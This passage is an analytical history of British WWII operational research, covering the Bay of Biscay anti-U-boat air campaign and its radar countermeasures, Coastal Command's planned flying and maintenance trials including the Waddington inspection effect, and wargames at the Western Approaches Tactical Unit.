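| February | 4,400 | 96 | 32 | 94 | 1 |
| March | 4,600 | 119 | 42 | 104 | 1 |
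| April | 4,200 | 117 | 52 | 156 | 1 |
| May | 5,350 | 112 | 98 | 210 | 7 |
| June | 5,900 | 72 | 60 | 181 | 4 |
| July | 8,700 | 77 | 81 | 118 | 13 |
| August | 7,000 | 43 | 7 | 24 | 5 |
| September | 8,000 | 62 | 21 | 38 | 2 |
| October | 6,000 | 75 | 12 | 25 | 0 |
| November | 7,000 | 44 | 7 | 16 | 2 |
| December | 6,000 | 56 | 15 | 36 | 1 |
| January 1944 | 5,000 | 97 | 22 | 51 | 3 |

Until the summer of 1942, a U-boat could recharge its batteries fairly safely after dark. Radar could guide an aircraft to within about a mile of it, but at shorter range the echo came back before the set had switched from sending to receiving, so the crew had to find the boat by eye. Squadron Leader Humphrey Leigh, working outside official channels, designed a searchlight that hung under a Wellington bomber. Coastal Command's chief, Philip Joubert, opposed it at first and later admitted his mistake.

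Only about ten Wellingtons had the Leigh Light that summer. Their effect was larger than their number suggests because they frightened some U-boat captains into surfacing by day, when every other aircraft could see them. Analysts called a force that could search at both times "balanced". They wanted an hour on the surface to be equally dangerous by day and by night, which requires:

F₁W₁/D = F₂W₂/N

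F₁ and F₂ are the hours flown by day and by night, W₁ and W₂ are the sweep widths by day and by night, and D and N are the hours of daylight and darkness. With McCue's sweep widths for June 1942, 13.6 miles by day and 10 by night, crews should have done 61% of their flying in daylight. If they divided their flying hours any other way, U-boats could surface at the safer time.

The Germans answered with Metox, a French receiver that picked up metre-wave radar. A U-boat with Metox could detect an aircraft 10 to 15 miles away, before the aircraft had detected it. This was possible because the radar signal reaching the boat weakens with the square of the distance, while the echo returning to the aircraft weakens with the fourth power. Sightings fell from 56 per 100 crossings in September 1942 to 21 in October and 11 in January.

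Metox may not explain the whole drop in contacts in the Bay, since the days were also getting shorter. American analysts found no comparable drop off Trinidad for aircraft with the same radar. They thought the receiver might have worked in the Bay partly by giving U-boat captains the confidence to surface at night again.

Early in 1943 Coastal Command's crews began using radar on a wavelength of about 10 centimetres, which Metox could not receive. According to Weapons and Warfare, a British bomber with a centimetre set crashed near Rotterdam on 2 February, giving the Germans a chance to discover the new wavelength. Coastal Command had opposed letting bombers use the radar over Europe first because of this risk. On 5 March the U-boat command's war diary mentioned the captured set as a sign that aircraft might be using wavelengths outside Metox's range.

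The U-boat command did not accept until September that Allied aircraft were locating its boats by radar. An early version of a new receiver, Naxos, went to sea in May but was too insensitive to detect the radar, so the Germans concluded that there was none. They suspected an infrared detector, and then their existing receiver, Metox, which gave off radio waves. A British prisoner strengthened that suspicion by telling them that aircraft homed in on Metox from great distances. In August Dönitz ordered his captains to switch it off.

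U-boats received a usable Naxos receiver in October. American analysts estimated that aircrews would have made 149 sightings without it between then and January. They made 46, or 31% of that number. Koopman's formula for a U-boat that detects the aircraft first gives 32% when used with McCue's sweep widths for the radar and the receiver. The two percentages are close, but both widths are rough estimates.

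Naxos also warned U-boats of aircraft that would never detect them. McCue calculated that a captain could expect about three such warnings each time he crossed the Bay, compared with one real radar contact every two crossings. Each time he dived in response, he needed another half hour on the surface to replace the battery power he had used.

### Fighting back, then staying down

On 27 April 1943, before Naxos worked, Dönitz tried a much riskier tactic. He ordered boats to cross the bay submerged at night, surface by day to recharge, and fight any aircraft that surprised them. The evidence for this tactic was thin. According to Weapons and Warfare, two boats had each shot down an aircraft in March, and a third had driven one off in April.

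In June the boats began crossing in groups of three to five, since an aircraft carried only enough depth charges to sink one. Coastal Command responded by flying aircraft in loose formation, so that a crew that found a group could call the others. About half of the aircraft that attacked through the boats' gunfire were hit. In July and August, when the fire was heaviest, about 11% of attacking aircraft were shot down, according to Walton. The command considered bombing from a safer height, but its scientists showed that the exchange of aircraft for U-boats strongly favoured the Allies, and crews kept attacking from low level.

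The order to fight gave crews far better targets. From February to April they sank one U-boat for every 42 sightings, and from May to July one for every ten. Wider spacing of depth charges and better aim, both introduced at about the same time, must account for some of the improvement. Weapons and Warfare lists 26 boats sunk and 17 damaged in the 97 days of the policy, which fits McCue's monthly figures. Walton's figure of 45 lost probably includes boats sunk outside the Bay.

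Around the end of July, Dönitz went back to maximum submergence, with boats surfacing only long enough to recharge their batteries. The sweep rate fell from 118 in July to 24 in August. Crews flew 83 hours per sighting from May to July and 464 over the next six months.

McCue's figures for the number of U-boats in the Bay imply that the average crossing lengthened from about two and a half days in the summer of 1942 to more than four after July 1943. A boat that crossed twice on each patrol therefore lost between three and four days it could have spent hunting ships. Early in 1944 the snorkel began to free U-boats from having to surface in the Bay.

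### The plan for 260 aircraft

While the new radar was still secret, two analysts in London, E. J. Williams and Stephen Raushenbush, had proposed a much larger offensive. Williams had moved from Coastal Command to the Admiralty, and Raushenbush was an American economist whom the US Navy had sent over in December 1942. Both wanted 260 aircraft in the Bay and expected 150 U-boat crossings a month. Raushenbush asked for 160 additional aircraft for four months and forecast 25 U-boats sunk each month. Williams asked for 190 additional aircraft for a year and forecast 22 sunk each month.

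Coastal Command tested the idea on a smaller scale. In nine days in February, its crews made 18 sightings and seven attacks but sank nothing. In a week in March, 41 U-boats crossed the bay, and crews flew 1,300 hours, made 26 sightings and sank one U-boat. In an April trial, they sank one in 980 hours. Weapons and Warfare treats the April trial as more efficient than the March one, but one sinking in each is too few to compare. Crews flew 89 hours per sighting in April, compared with 50 in March.

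Churchill's committee on the U-boat war considered the plans on 31 March. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, said that losing 190 bombers would mean calling off operations against Germany for four months. Charles Portal, the chief of the air staff, objected to moving bombers on the basis of "a theoretical calculation". Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought the Germans would "very easily" produce a new search receiver. The First Lord of the Admiralty replied that without the Bay offensive the Allies could not hope to sink enough U-boats to win.

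Air Marshal John Slessor, who had recently taken over Coastal Command, was also against the plan, even though his own command would have received the aircraft. He wanted to protect threatened convoys first and give the Bay whatever was left. He was angry that the Admiralty had sent him its paper only the day before it was due for discussion. In his memoirs he called the paper "slide-rule strategy of the worst kind". He argued that leadership, morale, courage and skill decided battles, and that nobody could reduce them to a formula.

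This objection was partly sound, because both plans relied on U-boats crossing much as before, and neither allowed for them staying on the surface to shoot at aircraft. But courage and leadership gave no reason to expect 130 aircraft to do as well as 260. Weapons and Warfare points out that Slessor's own case for protecting convoys also rested on calculations.

Churchill would not take the aircraft from Bomber Command and suggested asking the Americans. Within weeks Slessor had changed sides. He drafted the request for 72 long-range aircraft himself and described the Bay as "the trunk of the Atlantic U-boat menace". Weapons and Warfare does not identify who or what persuaded him. The American chiefs of staff replied on 1 May that they had no aircraft to spare.

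The shortage was partly a matter of priorities. In one paper the British Chiefs of Staff called long-range aircraft for home waters, "particularly the Bay of Biscay", a "primary and immediate need". Bruce, Australia's representative in London, complained in *Note by Bruce* that their recommendations still put Bomber Command first. Walton credits the scientists' analysis with overcoming this resistance and shifting resources to the Bay. The more detailed account in Weapons and Warfare contradicts him, since substantial American reinforcements arrived only in October, after the main battle.

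Coastal Command therefore fought with about half the planned force. From May to July it sank eight U-boats a month, a little over a third of what Williams had forecast. But only 87 boats a month were crossing the bay, rather than the 150 he had assumed. Scaling his forecast down for both the smaller force and the lighter traffic gives between six and seven sinkings a month, so the result was slightly better than his figures implied. His reasoning was only partly right, however, because he had expected the new radar to catch boats at night, and most of the fighting took place by day after Dönitz changed the boats' orders.

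Cherwell was wrong about the search receiver, which took the Germans about eight months to introduce. In his foreword to Waddington's history of the Coastal Command scientists, Slessor later praised "strategy by slide-rule" and gave Blackett, Williams, Larnder and their colleagues much of the credit for the victory in the Bay.

### McCue's reconstruction

The British tended to introduce new equipment in spring and the Germans to counter it in autumn. A sceptic could therefore argue that the sweep rate rose and fell with the length of the day, and that the equipment made no difference. The wartime analysts mentioned this possibility but never corrected for it.

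In his 1990 study, McCue corrected the sweep rate for seasonal changes in two ways. He used Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular cycles, to remove everything that repeated once a year. Separately, he fitted a straight line relating the sweep rate to hours of daylight, which explained only 14% of the variation. After either correction, the sweep rate still tended to rise when the British introduced a new radar and fall when the Germans introduced a countermeasure.

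McCue says this proves that equipment and tactics affected the sweep rate. It is good evidence, but two years of data cover each season only twice, and no statistical method can fully separate the effects of the seasons from those of changes that happened at the same time. McCue acknowledges that his first correction may remove some of the real effect of the new equipment.

He also noticed that the sweep rate was about 470 in January 1942, before the Leigh Light came into use. He suspects that codebreakers were secretly steering crews towards U-boats, and that someone gave the analysts inflated estimates of the number of boats to hide this. But crews made only five sightings that month. At the average sweep rate of the next three months, they would have made five or more by chance about one time in six.

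McCue then estimated how the sweep rate responded to a typical innovation. Night radar and centimetre radar raised it, and Metox, Naxos, an improved German cipher and maximum submergence lowered it. On average the effect appeared at once and disappeared within about two months, as the other side adapted or the novelty wore off. The effect of maximum submergence lasted longest, which is why he ranks it as the best German answer. It also needed no new equipment and worked against any radar.

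This estimate treats all innovations as equally important, and Dönitz ordered maximum submergence only twice. The monthly figures are more convincing. The sweep rate collapsed in August 1943, two months before Naxos worked, and did not fall much further once it did. The main complication is that in August Dönitz also recalled some boats and sent others through Spanish waters, where they may have been harder to find.

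A U-boat's purpose was to sink ships, so McCue built a model to measure the effect on shipping. In it, boats move each month between the Atlantic, the Bay and the repair yards until they are sunk. He ran the model for January 1942 to January 1944 under different assumptions. His standard run gives about 1,705 merchant ships sunk, compared with the actual 1,650.

| Change to the campaign | Merchant ships sunk | Difference from standard run |
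|---|---|---|
| No Bay patrols, but U-boats still submerge | 1,734 | +31 |
| No Bay patrols, and U-boats cross on the surface | 1,848 | +145 |
| Patrols as before, maximum submergence throughout | 1,568 | −139 |
| Patrols as before, U-boats cross on the surface | 1,822 | +115 |
| Working Naxos from April 1943 | 1,714 | +7 |
| Twice the repair capacity in France | 1,859 | +156 |
| No U-boats to refuel others at sea | 1,219 | −484 |

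(McCue prints differences of 26 in the first row and 39 in the third, but his own totals give 31 and 139.)

According to the model, the patrols saved 145 ships, about four fifths of them by slowing the U-boats' crossings. Sinking U-boats saved few ships because French yards already had more boats than they could repair, so a boat that survived its return crossing often had to wait for repairs.

The model also suggests that Dönitz would have sunk more ships by sending his boats across the Bay on the surface and accepting the losses. Maximum submergence protected the U-boats, but the days lost in the Bay prevented more sinkings than the extra survivors added. That conclusion assumes that crews would have kept sailing under such losses, and that aircraft would have gone on sinking the same share of the boats they sighted. The contest between radar and receivers, which occupied many scientists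 on both sides, makes little difference in the model compared with fuel and repairs.

### Would the hours have done more around convoys?

McCue also compared the labour needed to sink U-boats in the Bay with the labour needed to build them. Each flying hour took about 33 hours of work by airmen and ground crew, so sinking each of the 44 U-boats took about 78,000 hours on average. Building a U-boat took at least 250,000. But this comparison leaves out the work of building the aircraft. It also doesn't show how many ships the same flying could have saved elsewhere, which is what matters because the Allies were trying to save ships.

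Philip Morse and George Kimball compared the alternatives for the second half of 1942. McCue repeats their estimates of the ships saved by 100 sorties, or about 1,000 flying hours:

| Use of the aircraft | Ships saved per 100 sorties |
|---|---|
| Escorting convoys known to be threatened | 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay | 5 |
| Escorting any convoy | 3 |
| Bombing the U-boat bases in France | 1 |

The estimate of ships saved by the Bay patrols was too high. It assumes that every 100 sorties sank half a U-boat, that each sinking saved eight ships, and that delaying other U-boats saved one more. At that rate, aircraft would have sunk 11 or 12 U-boats in the second half of 1942, but McCue's table lists only four. Using the true number reduces the saving to between two and three ships per 100 sorties, slightly fewer than escorting convoys indiscriminately would have saved.

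From May to July 1943, crews sank 1.2 U-boats per 1,000 hours, which by the same calculation would save about ten ships. That is probably also too high, because each U-boat was sinking far fewer ships by then. McCue's model gives a much lower average of 1.4 ships per 1,000 hours for the whole campaign (145 ships in 104,000 hours), and all of these figures are far below 30.

The advantage of escorting threatened convoys depended on knowing which convoys were threatened. According to Walton, signals intelligence could identify them with about 90% reliability. When it failed, crews spent most of their time over convoys with no U-boat nearby.

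Threatened convoys could also use only a limited amount of flying. *Offensive Search* considers a force of 40 aircraft, able to fly 200 sorties a month. Giving every threatened convoy four sorties a day, which had cut losses by about two thirds in 1942, would take only 80 sorties a month. In practice, weather and distance kept aircraft away from more than half of the threatened convoys, which lowers the overall reduction in losses to about 30%.

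The alternative was to send all 40 aircraft to the Bay. The analysts imagined an enemy with 100 U-boats, half of them at sea, who built five a month and lost five. If aircraft sighted every crossing and a tenth of sightings led to a sinking, the fleet would eventually shrink to 50 boats and shipping losses would halve. But this would happen slowly:

U-boats left after t months = 50 + 50 exp(−t/10)

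After six months the fleet would still have 77 U-boats. It would be only about a tenth smaller on average over that period than without the offensive, but more than a third smaller over 30 months. The aircraft would do more good over convoys in a short war, though they could do more over the Bay in a long one.

By the analysts' own figures, however, the navy could have covered both the threatened convoys and the Bay. After sending 80 sorties to the convoys, it would have had 120 left for the Bay, and many of the aircraft there probably lacked the range to reach a convoy in mid-ocean anyway. Slessor's original priorities, with threatened convoys first and the Bay second, fit these figures well. The additional aircraft Williams wanted are harder to justify, at least until every threatened convoy within reach had an escort.

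## The squadron trial of planned flying and maintenance

The plans for the Bay relied solely on more aircraft to increase flying hours. Yet a long-range aircraft flew only about 50 hours a month, or 7% of the time. In 1942 the Operational Research Section at Coastal Command began to study whether existing aircraft could fly more. E. J. Williams started the work, and Cecil Gordon, a biologist, supervised it.

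Walton estimates that a single attack on a U-boat took 55,000 man-hours or more, counting pilots, maintenance staff and other people on the ground. If an attack took 300 hours of flying, that is about 180 man-hours for each hour in the air. McCue's figure for the Bay was 33. The two figures probably differ mainly in how many ground staff they count. The labour needed for each sighting also depended on how hard U-boats were to find. At McCue's rate, a sighting in the Bay took about 2,700 man-hours from May to July 1943 and 15,000 over the next six months, when the boats stayed submerged as much as they could.

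### Why a squadron can be too ready

Serviceability, the RAF's term for the share of a squadron's aircraft that are ready to fly, can be a misleading measure of maintenance because a squadron can raise it by flying less. Aircraft need servicing and repair largely because they fly, so if a squadron stopped flying altogether, its ground crews would eventually have every aircraft ready.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a squadron has 20 aircraft and four repair gangs, and that each sortie creates two days' work for one gang. The gangs can then support at most two sorties a day. Leaving out the time spent in the air, the squadron might look like this:

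| | One sortie a day | Two sorties a day |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs at work | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Aircraft under repair | 2 | 4 |
| Aircraft waiting for a gang | 0 | 4 |
| Aircraft ready to fly | 18 (90%) | 12 (60%) |

A commander who looked only at readiness would prefer the first column, in which the squadron flies half as much and half of its ground crew are idle.

The four waiting aircraft keep the gangs busy when the supply of work is uneven, though they may look like a sign of bad management. If fog stops all flying for two days, the gangs finish the four aircraft they are working on and start on the four that were waiting. The squadron then has 16 aircraft ready, and it makes up all the missed sorties by flying four a day for the next two days. Without the waiting aircraft, the gangs would have run out of work during the fog, and the squadron could not have recovered the lost labour.

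Such interruptions were common. At the end of 1942 the section began studying how weather affected operations. According to the Air Ministry, its first figures, from one group of squadrons, showed that about 16% of planned sorties never took off. Crews cut short another 10%, which were about half as useful as complete ones, and officers had not even ordered a further 5% because the weather was obviously too bad. In total, about a quarter of the desired flying was lost, so work must have reached the ground crews irregularly. Minor aircraft faults caused only a fifth of the cancellations, or about 3% of planned sorties. This low figure does not prove that squadrons had aircraft to spare, since officers presumably planned only the sorties they had aircraft for.

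The scientists gradually concluded that the basic limit on flying was the amount of maintenance the ground crews could do. If planners allowed for the right number of days without flying, bad weather need not reduce total flying over a long period.

In a report of 15 November 1942, the section argued that the right level of readiness for a squadron was not necessarily a high one. It had examined how long aircraft spent flying, under maintenance, waiting for spare parts or tools, and standing ready but unused. Coastal Command then allotted ground crew by the number of aircraft in a squadron. The section pointed out that a squadron flying 1,752 hours a month could not create the same amount of work as one flying 876, so the number of men should depend on the hours flown.

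In the example, if the squadron receives ten more aircraft but no more maintenance gangs, it can still fly only two sorties a day in the long run. Its readiness nevertheless rises from 60% to 73%, because the extra aircraft stand ready with nobody to service them if they fly. The section's first reports had concluded simply that a larger offensive needed more aircraft, which could be true only if the men to maintain them came too.

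High readiness is still useful in an emergency. If fog cancels a patrol, the squadron can often fly it later in the week, but the scientists recognised that sorties missed during a convoy battle could be lost for good. A squadron that protects convoys may therefore be right to keep some aircraft idle, even though it will fly fewer hours.

### Five months with 502 Squadron

To test its ideas, the section drew up a flying plan for 502 Squadron, which flew twin-engined Whitley bombers on routine patrols against U-boats. The squadron was to fly whenever the weather was fit. The planners then raised the number of sorties per fit day, one at a time, until one aircraft was always waiting for men to work on it. At that point the maintenance organisation as a whole was fully employed.

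One observer noted the state of every aircraft each half-hour. These records let the scientists separate time under maintenance from time waiting for spares. They also recorded what the men were doing, because one trade could hold up the rest. If every aircraft needed an electrician, for example, aircraft could queue while the engine fitters stood idle.

The trial lasted five months. In three of them, the squadron flew 61% more per aircraft than its own previous maximum, and 79% more than the best average any squadron had achieved over a single period. The Air Ministry credits most of this to the flying plan, since the trial kept the maintenance organisation busy but otherwise changed it little.

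HistoryNet makes the larger claim that the study produced a simple formula for routine maintenance which doubled each aircraft's monthly flying hours. Both claims could be right if they use different baselines. If the squadron's average before the trial had been 80% of its best, beating its best by 61% would have doubled its average. But the Air Ministry's history gives neither the average nor the hours behind its percentages, so the 61% is the safer figure.

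The squadron's previous maximum is also a demanding baseline, because it probably came in a month when the weather was good and little went wrong. With similar luck, the trial might have beaten that record slightly, but it would hardly have beaten it by 61% in three separate months. The other two months were presumably less impressive. Since the planners increased the flying in steps, one or both may have come before the squadron reached full capacity.

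The trial had no comparison squadron flying in the old way over the same months. The Air Ministry's history does not give dates for the five months, so it is hard to check whether better weather or a better supply of spares contributed. The men also knew that someone was recording their work every half-hour, and may have worked harder as a result. Other squadrons may have flown less because their commanders needed them to hold aircraft back for emergencies, so part of 502's advantage over them could have come from its steady programme of patrols.

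The choice of squadron may also have affected the result, since a well-run squadron might have responded better to the plan than a poor one. Going by the two percentages, 502's previous maximum was already 11% higher than the best average of any squadron, but comparing a peak with an average does not prove that 502 was unusually good.

Hours per aircraft are also an incomplete measure of success if labour is the scarce resource, because a squadron with twice as many ground crew could fly more per aircraft without using anyone's time better. The trial made few changes to the organisation, so extra men are unlikely to explain the result, but hours per man would have been a more direct test. The result is strong evidence that 502 Squadron had been flying well below its capacity, but weaker evidence that every squadron could gain 61%. It does not show how many more U-boats the extra hours would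 find, which depended on the later factors in the chain from flying hours to kills.

### When inspections caused breakdowns

The section also studied whether the routine inspections after every 50 hours of flying were worth doing. The inspections were meant to find worn parts before they failed. If they worked, breakdowns should have been rare just after an inspection and become more common as the next one approached.

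The scientists plotted unscheduled repairs against the hours an aircraft had flown since its last inspection. Repairs jumped just after the inspection, then declined to about six in each ten-hour interval by the time the next one was due. C. H. Waddington, whose book describes the study, concluded that inspection was "doing positive harm by disturbing a relatively satisfactory state of affairs". The industrial engineer James Ignizio named the pattern after Waddington and quotes this passage in *The Waddington Effect, C4U-Compliance, and Subsequent Impact on Force Readiness* (2010).

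Waddington also observed that breakdowns had not begun to rise again after 40 to 50 hours, so the inspections seemed to be coming too early as well as causing faults. This was a good reason to try a longer interval, but the scientists could not determine how long it should be because they had no records of what happened to aircraft that flew well past 50 hours. A simple count of repairs also counts a loose panel the same as a failing engine. An inspection that caused several small faults might still be worthwhile if it prevented one crash.

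Some of the jump may also have come from mechanics noticing faults during an inspection and leaving them for later, or from aircrews reporting more problems because they looked more carefully at an aircraft that had just left the hangar. Neither possibility explains why breakdowns did not rise later in the cycle.

According to Ignizio, the scientists recommended longer maintenance intervals, changes to the list of parts that mechanics inspected, better scheduling of the men and clearer written instructions. He says these changes increased the effective size of Coastal Command's air fleet by more than 60%. *Quantifying maintenance risk*, a 2025 column by the mechanic Mike Busch for the American pilots' association AOPA, also credits longer intervals and less scheduled maintenance with increasing flying hours by more than 60%.

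This figure looks very much like the 61% from 502 Squadron. If it is, both writers have attributed the result of a flying plan to a change in inspections, and extended it from one squadron of Whitleys to the whole command. The Air Ministry says the trial left maintenance largely unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the writers' account. Longer intervals between inspections must have saved some labour, but it is unclear how much extra flying they produced by themselves.

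According to Ignizio, two squadrons at Ballykelly in Northern Ireland had about 40 Liberators in July 1943, but only about 20 were ready at any one time. He treats this as the failure that Waddington's team had to correct. By Gordon's reasoning, this number alone does not show a failure. Half the aircraft might have been out of action because the ground crews were inefficient, or because the squadrons were flying as much as those crews could support.

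Maintenance engineers later came to similar conclusions about inspections. AOPA credits Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap, who worked for United Airlines in the 1960s, with rediscovering that less maintenance could be better. Their research led to reliability-centred maintenance, now the basis of maintenance at airlines and in air forces.

In a February 2025 study, which the AOPA column describes, Daniele Scarpazza and Joseph Hutter looked for the same pattern in small piston-engined aeroplanes. They found, using American records of accidents and serious incidents from 2008 to 2024, that most of the 983 caused purely by the aircraft had happened soon after an inspection, but so had most of the 579 caused purely by people. Many private owners fly little from one annual inspection to the next, and flying schools usually inspect their aircraft every 100 hours, so few aeroplanes fly many hours between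 inspections.

The researchers therefore used the human-caused accidents as a baseline, assuming that a pilot's mistakes do not depend on when a mechanic last inspected the aeroplane. Relative to that baseline, an accident caused by the aircraft was 34% more likely in the first hour after an inspection. The excess disappeared after 31 hours. The relative risk was lowest at 188 hours, 44% below the baseline, and rose above the baseline again after 327 hours. Busch suggests inspecting every 300 hours or two years instead of every 100 hours or one year.

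The early part of this curve supports Waddington's explanation, and the later rise shows that aircraft do eventually need the inspection, which his records could not show. The baseline may be unreliable just after an inspection, because an owner whose aeroplane has spent weeks in the workshop may be out of practice and make more mistakes. The study would then understate the early risk from maintenance. The figures for long intervals also come from the unusual aeroplanes that fly hundreds of hours without an inspection, and these may differ from the rest in other ways.

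### From one squadron to the whole air force

From 502 Squadron's half-hourly records, the section could calculate how much a Whitley squadron should fly and how many men it needed. The section then worked out a system for every type of aircraft and helped design the staff organisation to run it. By mid-1943, according to Walton, one of the section's four groups worked on planned flying and maintenance. That group eventually became the largest.

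HistoryNet says all of Coastal Command's units adopted the method quickly. The opposition it describes was mostly personal irritation. When T. E. Easterfield, who worked on the study, arrived at one base, the commander wondered aloud what yet another scientist could find to do there. Easterfield remembered Gordon as brilliant but abrasive. One older officer called Gordon "marvelously efficient" but, of course, no gentleman.

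In 1944 J. J. Vincent, who had worked with Gordon, took the approach to Transport Command. At Lyneham, its main British base, his staff observed mechanics every half-hour and found that a man on duty did seven and a half hours' work at his trade each day. They could then calculate how many men a given flying programme needed, allowing for leave and sickness. They also worked out how many men should work on an aircraft at once, given the space around it.

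By June 1945 the RAF was teaching the system to its officers. The Officers Advanced Training School's *Planned Flying and Servicing* (1945) gives the example of a training airfield with room for 20 aircraft to operate at once. If they fly ten hours a day on the 20 days a month likely to have suitable weather, they can fly 4,000 hours a month. Since each aircraft spends about three hours in every ten taxiing or refuelling, the airfield needs 28 ready aircraft to keep 20 in use. It also has a reserve pool, with about half its aircraft ready to fly and half waiting for repair. The aircraft waiting for repair give the ground crews work in bad weather, and the repaired aircraft allow extra flying when the weather clears.

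According to the same course notes, 15 men could complete a minor inspection in a day, using 120 man-hours, while five men would take about a week and use 160. Officers were to check flying hours both per aircraft and per man. A unit with high hours per aircraft but low hours per man probably had too many men.

The RAF kept using the system after the war. *Planned Flying and Planned Servicing*, a chapter of an RAF manual amended in January 1955, tells commanders to keep enough unserviceable aircraft to employ their servicing crews efficiently. By then, each mechanic had a card listing his tasks in order, with the tools and parts he needed and the average time for each task. The manual says planned servicing saved 10 to 30% of man-hours and cut the time to service an aircraft by at least half, but it cites no trial or records to support those figures.

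Gordon's own reputation faded faster. In 1948 he dined with Blackett, Charles Goodeve and Henry Tizard at the meeting that led to Britain's first operational research club (Rosenhead, 1989, *Operational Research at the Crossroads*). He also tried and failed to establish operational research in civilian government, including at the Board of Trade.

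## War games at the Western Approaches Tactical Unit

In January 1942 the navy set up the Western Approaches Tactical Unit (WATU) to study convoy tactics by playing war games on a floor in Liverpool. Tactics were harder to test than the servicing of 502 Squadron's Whitleys, which was much the same whether or not the crews met a U-boat. Where an escort should search after a ship is torpedoed, for example, depends on what the U-boat's captain does next, and escort crews seldom knew.

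The unit's head, Commander (later Captain) Gilbert Roberts, was a gunnery specialist whom the navy had discharged in 1938 with tuberculosis. He had taught at the navy's Tactical School before the war and was keen on wargames, but he knew little about hunting submarines. According to Historic UK's *Wrens, Wargames and the Battle of the Atlantic*, his first staff were two other retired officers and four officers of the Women's Royal Naval Service, known as Wrens. Younger women joined them, including 19-year-old Janet Okell.

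The navy already used wargames for training and analysis. In 1938 it ran one on the defence of Atlantic trade, according to Blackwell's synopsis of a book that reprints the rules. *Western Approaches Tactical Unit* (Carlson 2025), the most critical account of the unit, traces Roberts's game to the navy's rules of 1921 and 1929.

### How a game worked

The board was a floor of brown linoleum with a painted grid, on which ten inches stood for one nautical mile. Players commanding escorts stood behind canvas screens and looked out through peepholes, while those playing U-boats could see everything. The Wrens drew the escorts' tracks in white chalk and the U-boats' in green, which was almost invisible against the brown from an angle.

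Players had two minutes to decide on each move. They wrote their orders on slips of paper so the other side could not overhear, and the Wrens worked out what happened. Roberts gave them figures for each vessel's speed and turning, for the range of torpedoes and Asdic, and for visibility at night.

Each move covered about two minutes of the battle. In that time a convoy making 10 knots advanced a third of a mile, or just over three inches on the floor, while a surfaced U-boat at 17 knots covered nearly six inches. A boat one mile behind the last ships could catch them in four or five moves. After the game, the players could look at both sets of tracks and discuss where the U-boats had been and what the escorts had missed.

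### A ship hit in the middle of a convoy

*The Wargame That Revealed a Nazi U-Boat Tactic* (Parkin, 2020), an extract from a popular book about the unit, describes how the staff found their first tactic. They replayed the December 1941 battle around convoy HG 76, moving the pieces to match the official reports. The convoy had 48 ships in 12 columns and was six miles wide. Roberts noticed that the merchant ship Annavore had been sunk near the centre, although most officers believed that U-boats fired from outside a convoy. He put a torpedo's range at about two and a half miles, so a shot from either side would not have reached her.

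Roberts telephoned submarine headquarters in London and reached Admiral Max Horton, who had commanded submarines in the First World War. He asked whether Horton would ever have crept in among a convoy's ships to fire. Horton replied that he would, and that it was the only way to press home an attack.

That night Roberts, Okell and Jean Laidlaw, who handled the unit's statistics, placed a U-boat among the columns and worked backwards through the battle. The only approach that seemed to work was from astern, where lookouts rarely watched, and on the surface, where the boat was faster than the convoy. They supposed that after firing it would dive, let the convoy pass overhead and end up astern again. Escorts at that time usually raced outwards and dropped depth charges at random, so they would have been moving away from it.

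Roberts then played the U-boat while the two women tried a different response. They placed the escorts around the convoy and had each one sweep a triangle, listening for the U-boat. They found it immediately. The next morning they demonstrated the manoeuvre to Admiral Percy Noble, the sceptical commander-in-chief, and Laidlaw told him she had named it Raspberry, after the rude noise, as an insult to Hitler.

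Under the navy's convoy instructions, any escort that saw a ship torpedoed was to fire two white rockets and say "raspberry" over the radio. Escorts ahead of the convoy kept their course and fired star shells to light up the sea. Those on the sides and astern came in towards the convoy at 15 knots. One of them swept the water behind the convoy, while the others turned near its edge and swept outwards for 10 to 12 minutes, a distance of two and a half to three miles, before returning to their stations.

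### How far to trust the story

Parkin's book and an earlier one, Mark Williams's 1979 biography of Roberts, draw heavily on Roberts's unpublished memoirs. According to Carlson, Roberts wrote most of them in the mid-to-late 1960s, when he was in poor health and his memory was failing. StrategyPage's *Book Review* says that Williams includes more about tactics than Parkin does, but makes careless errors in names and provides no footnotes. Roberts helped Williams with the book and then disapproved of it.

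Other evidence suggests that Roberts's memory was unreliable. He later said that nobody at the prewar Tactical School had mentioned submarines or attacks on convoys. But in a 1947 lecture he had described a short game played there in which a fleet escorted a convoy against an enemy with submarines.

Carlson compared the memoirs with Admiralty files and found that Raspberry probably took more than a month to develop, not one night. In early April 1942 Roberts explained it to Admiral Cecil Usborne, who had chosen him for the job, and escorts seem to have first used it in May. Raspberry was largely a revision of Buttercup, a manoeuvre by Commander Frederic Walker, whose group had defended HG 76. Only the group's commander could order Buttercup, which sent escorts only to the side from which the attack seemed to have come, whereas any escort could start Raspberry, which covered the whole perimeter.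 In 1948, long before Roberts wrote his memoirs, a colleague of Walker's described Buttercup as the forerunner of WATU's manoeuvres.

The reasoning about HG 76 also has gaps. A German steam torpedo could run more than six miles, so a U-boat well outside the convoy could have hit a ship at its centre. The replay used the tracks of three U-boats, but Carlson counts four sunk in the battle, so the replay left out at least one boat. The staff had ruled out other routes only under their assumptions about which boats were present and what their torpedoes could do.

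Carlson goes further and says that German documents and captains' biographies contradict Roberts's description of boats firing from between the columns and then diving. Lloyd and colleagues, however, write that some of the "aces" did get inside convoys and leave by the rear. Both could be right if Roberts mistook the method of a few famous captains for the usual one.

Raspberry did not depend much on whether a U-boat had fired from inside or outside the convoy, because star shells and a sweep around the whole perimeter could force a surfaced U-boat to dive in either case.

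The Royal Navy cancelled Raspberry in May 1943 in favour of another manoeuvre, Banana, but the Royal Australian Navy (1943) was still issuing instructions for Raspberry that September. The escort commander was to decide before dark whether his ships should fire illuminating rockets during the manoeuvre, based on the weather, the size of the convoy and the number of escorts. These orders are good evidence that navies used Raspberry, but they don't include any results.

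### Horton against Okell

Horton replaced Noble in November 1942 and soon visited the unit to play a U-boat captain. Roberts chose Okell, who was 20, to command the escorts. According to the usual account, she beat Horton in all five games, and he approved her method, Beta Search, for the navy's standing orders.

Beta Search was a way of finding a U-boat that an escort had sighted following a convoy. In Walker's earlier Alpha Search, the escort steered straight for the boat until it dived, then zigzagged across the spot. In Beta Search, the escort steered slightly to one side, which was supposed to make the U-boat's captain dive and run parallel to the convoy. The escort could then cut across his expected path. Carlson points out that the two searches used the same pattern and differed only in when the escort turned towards the boat.

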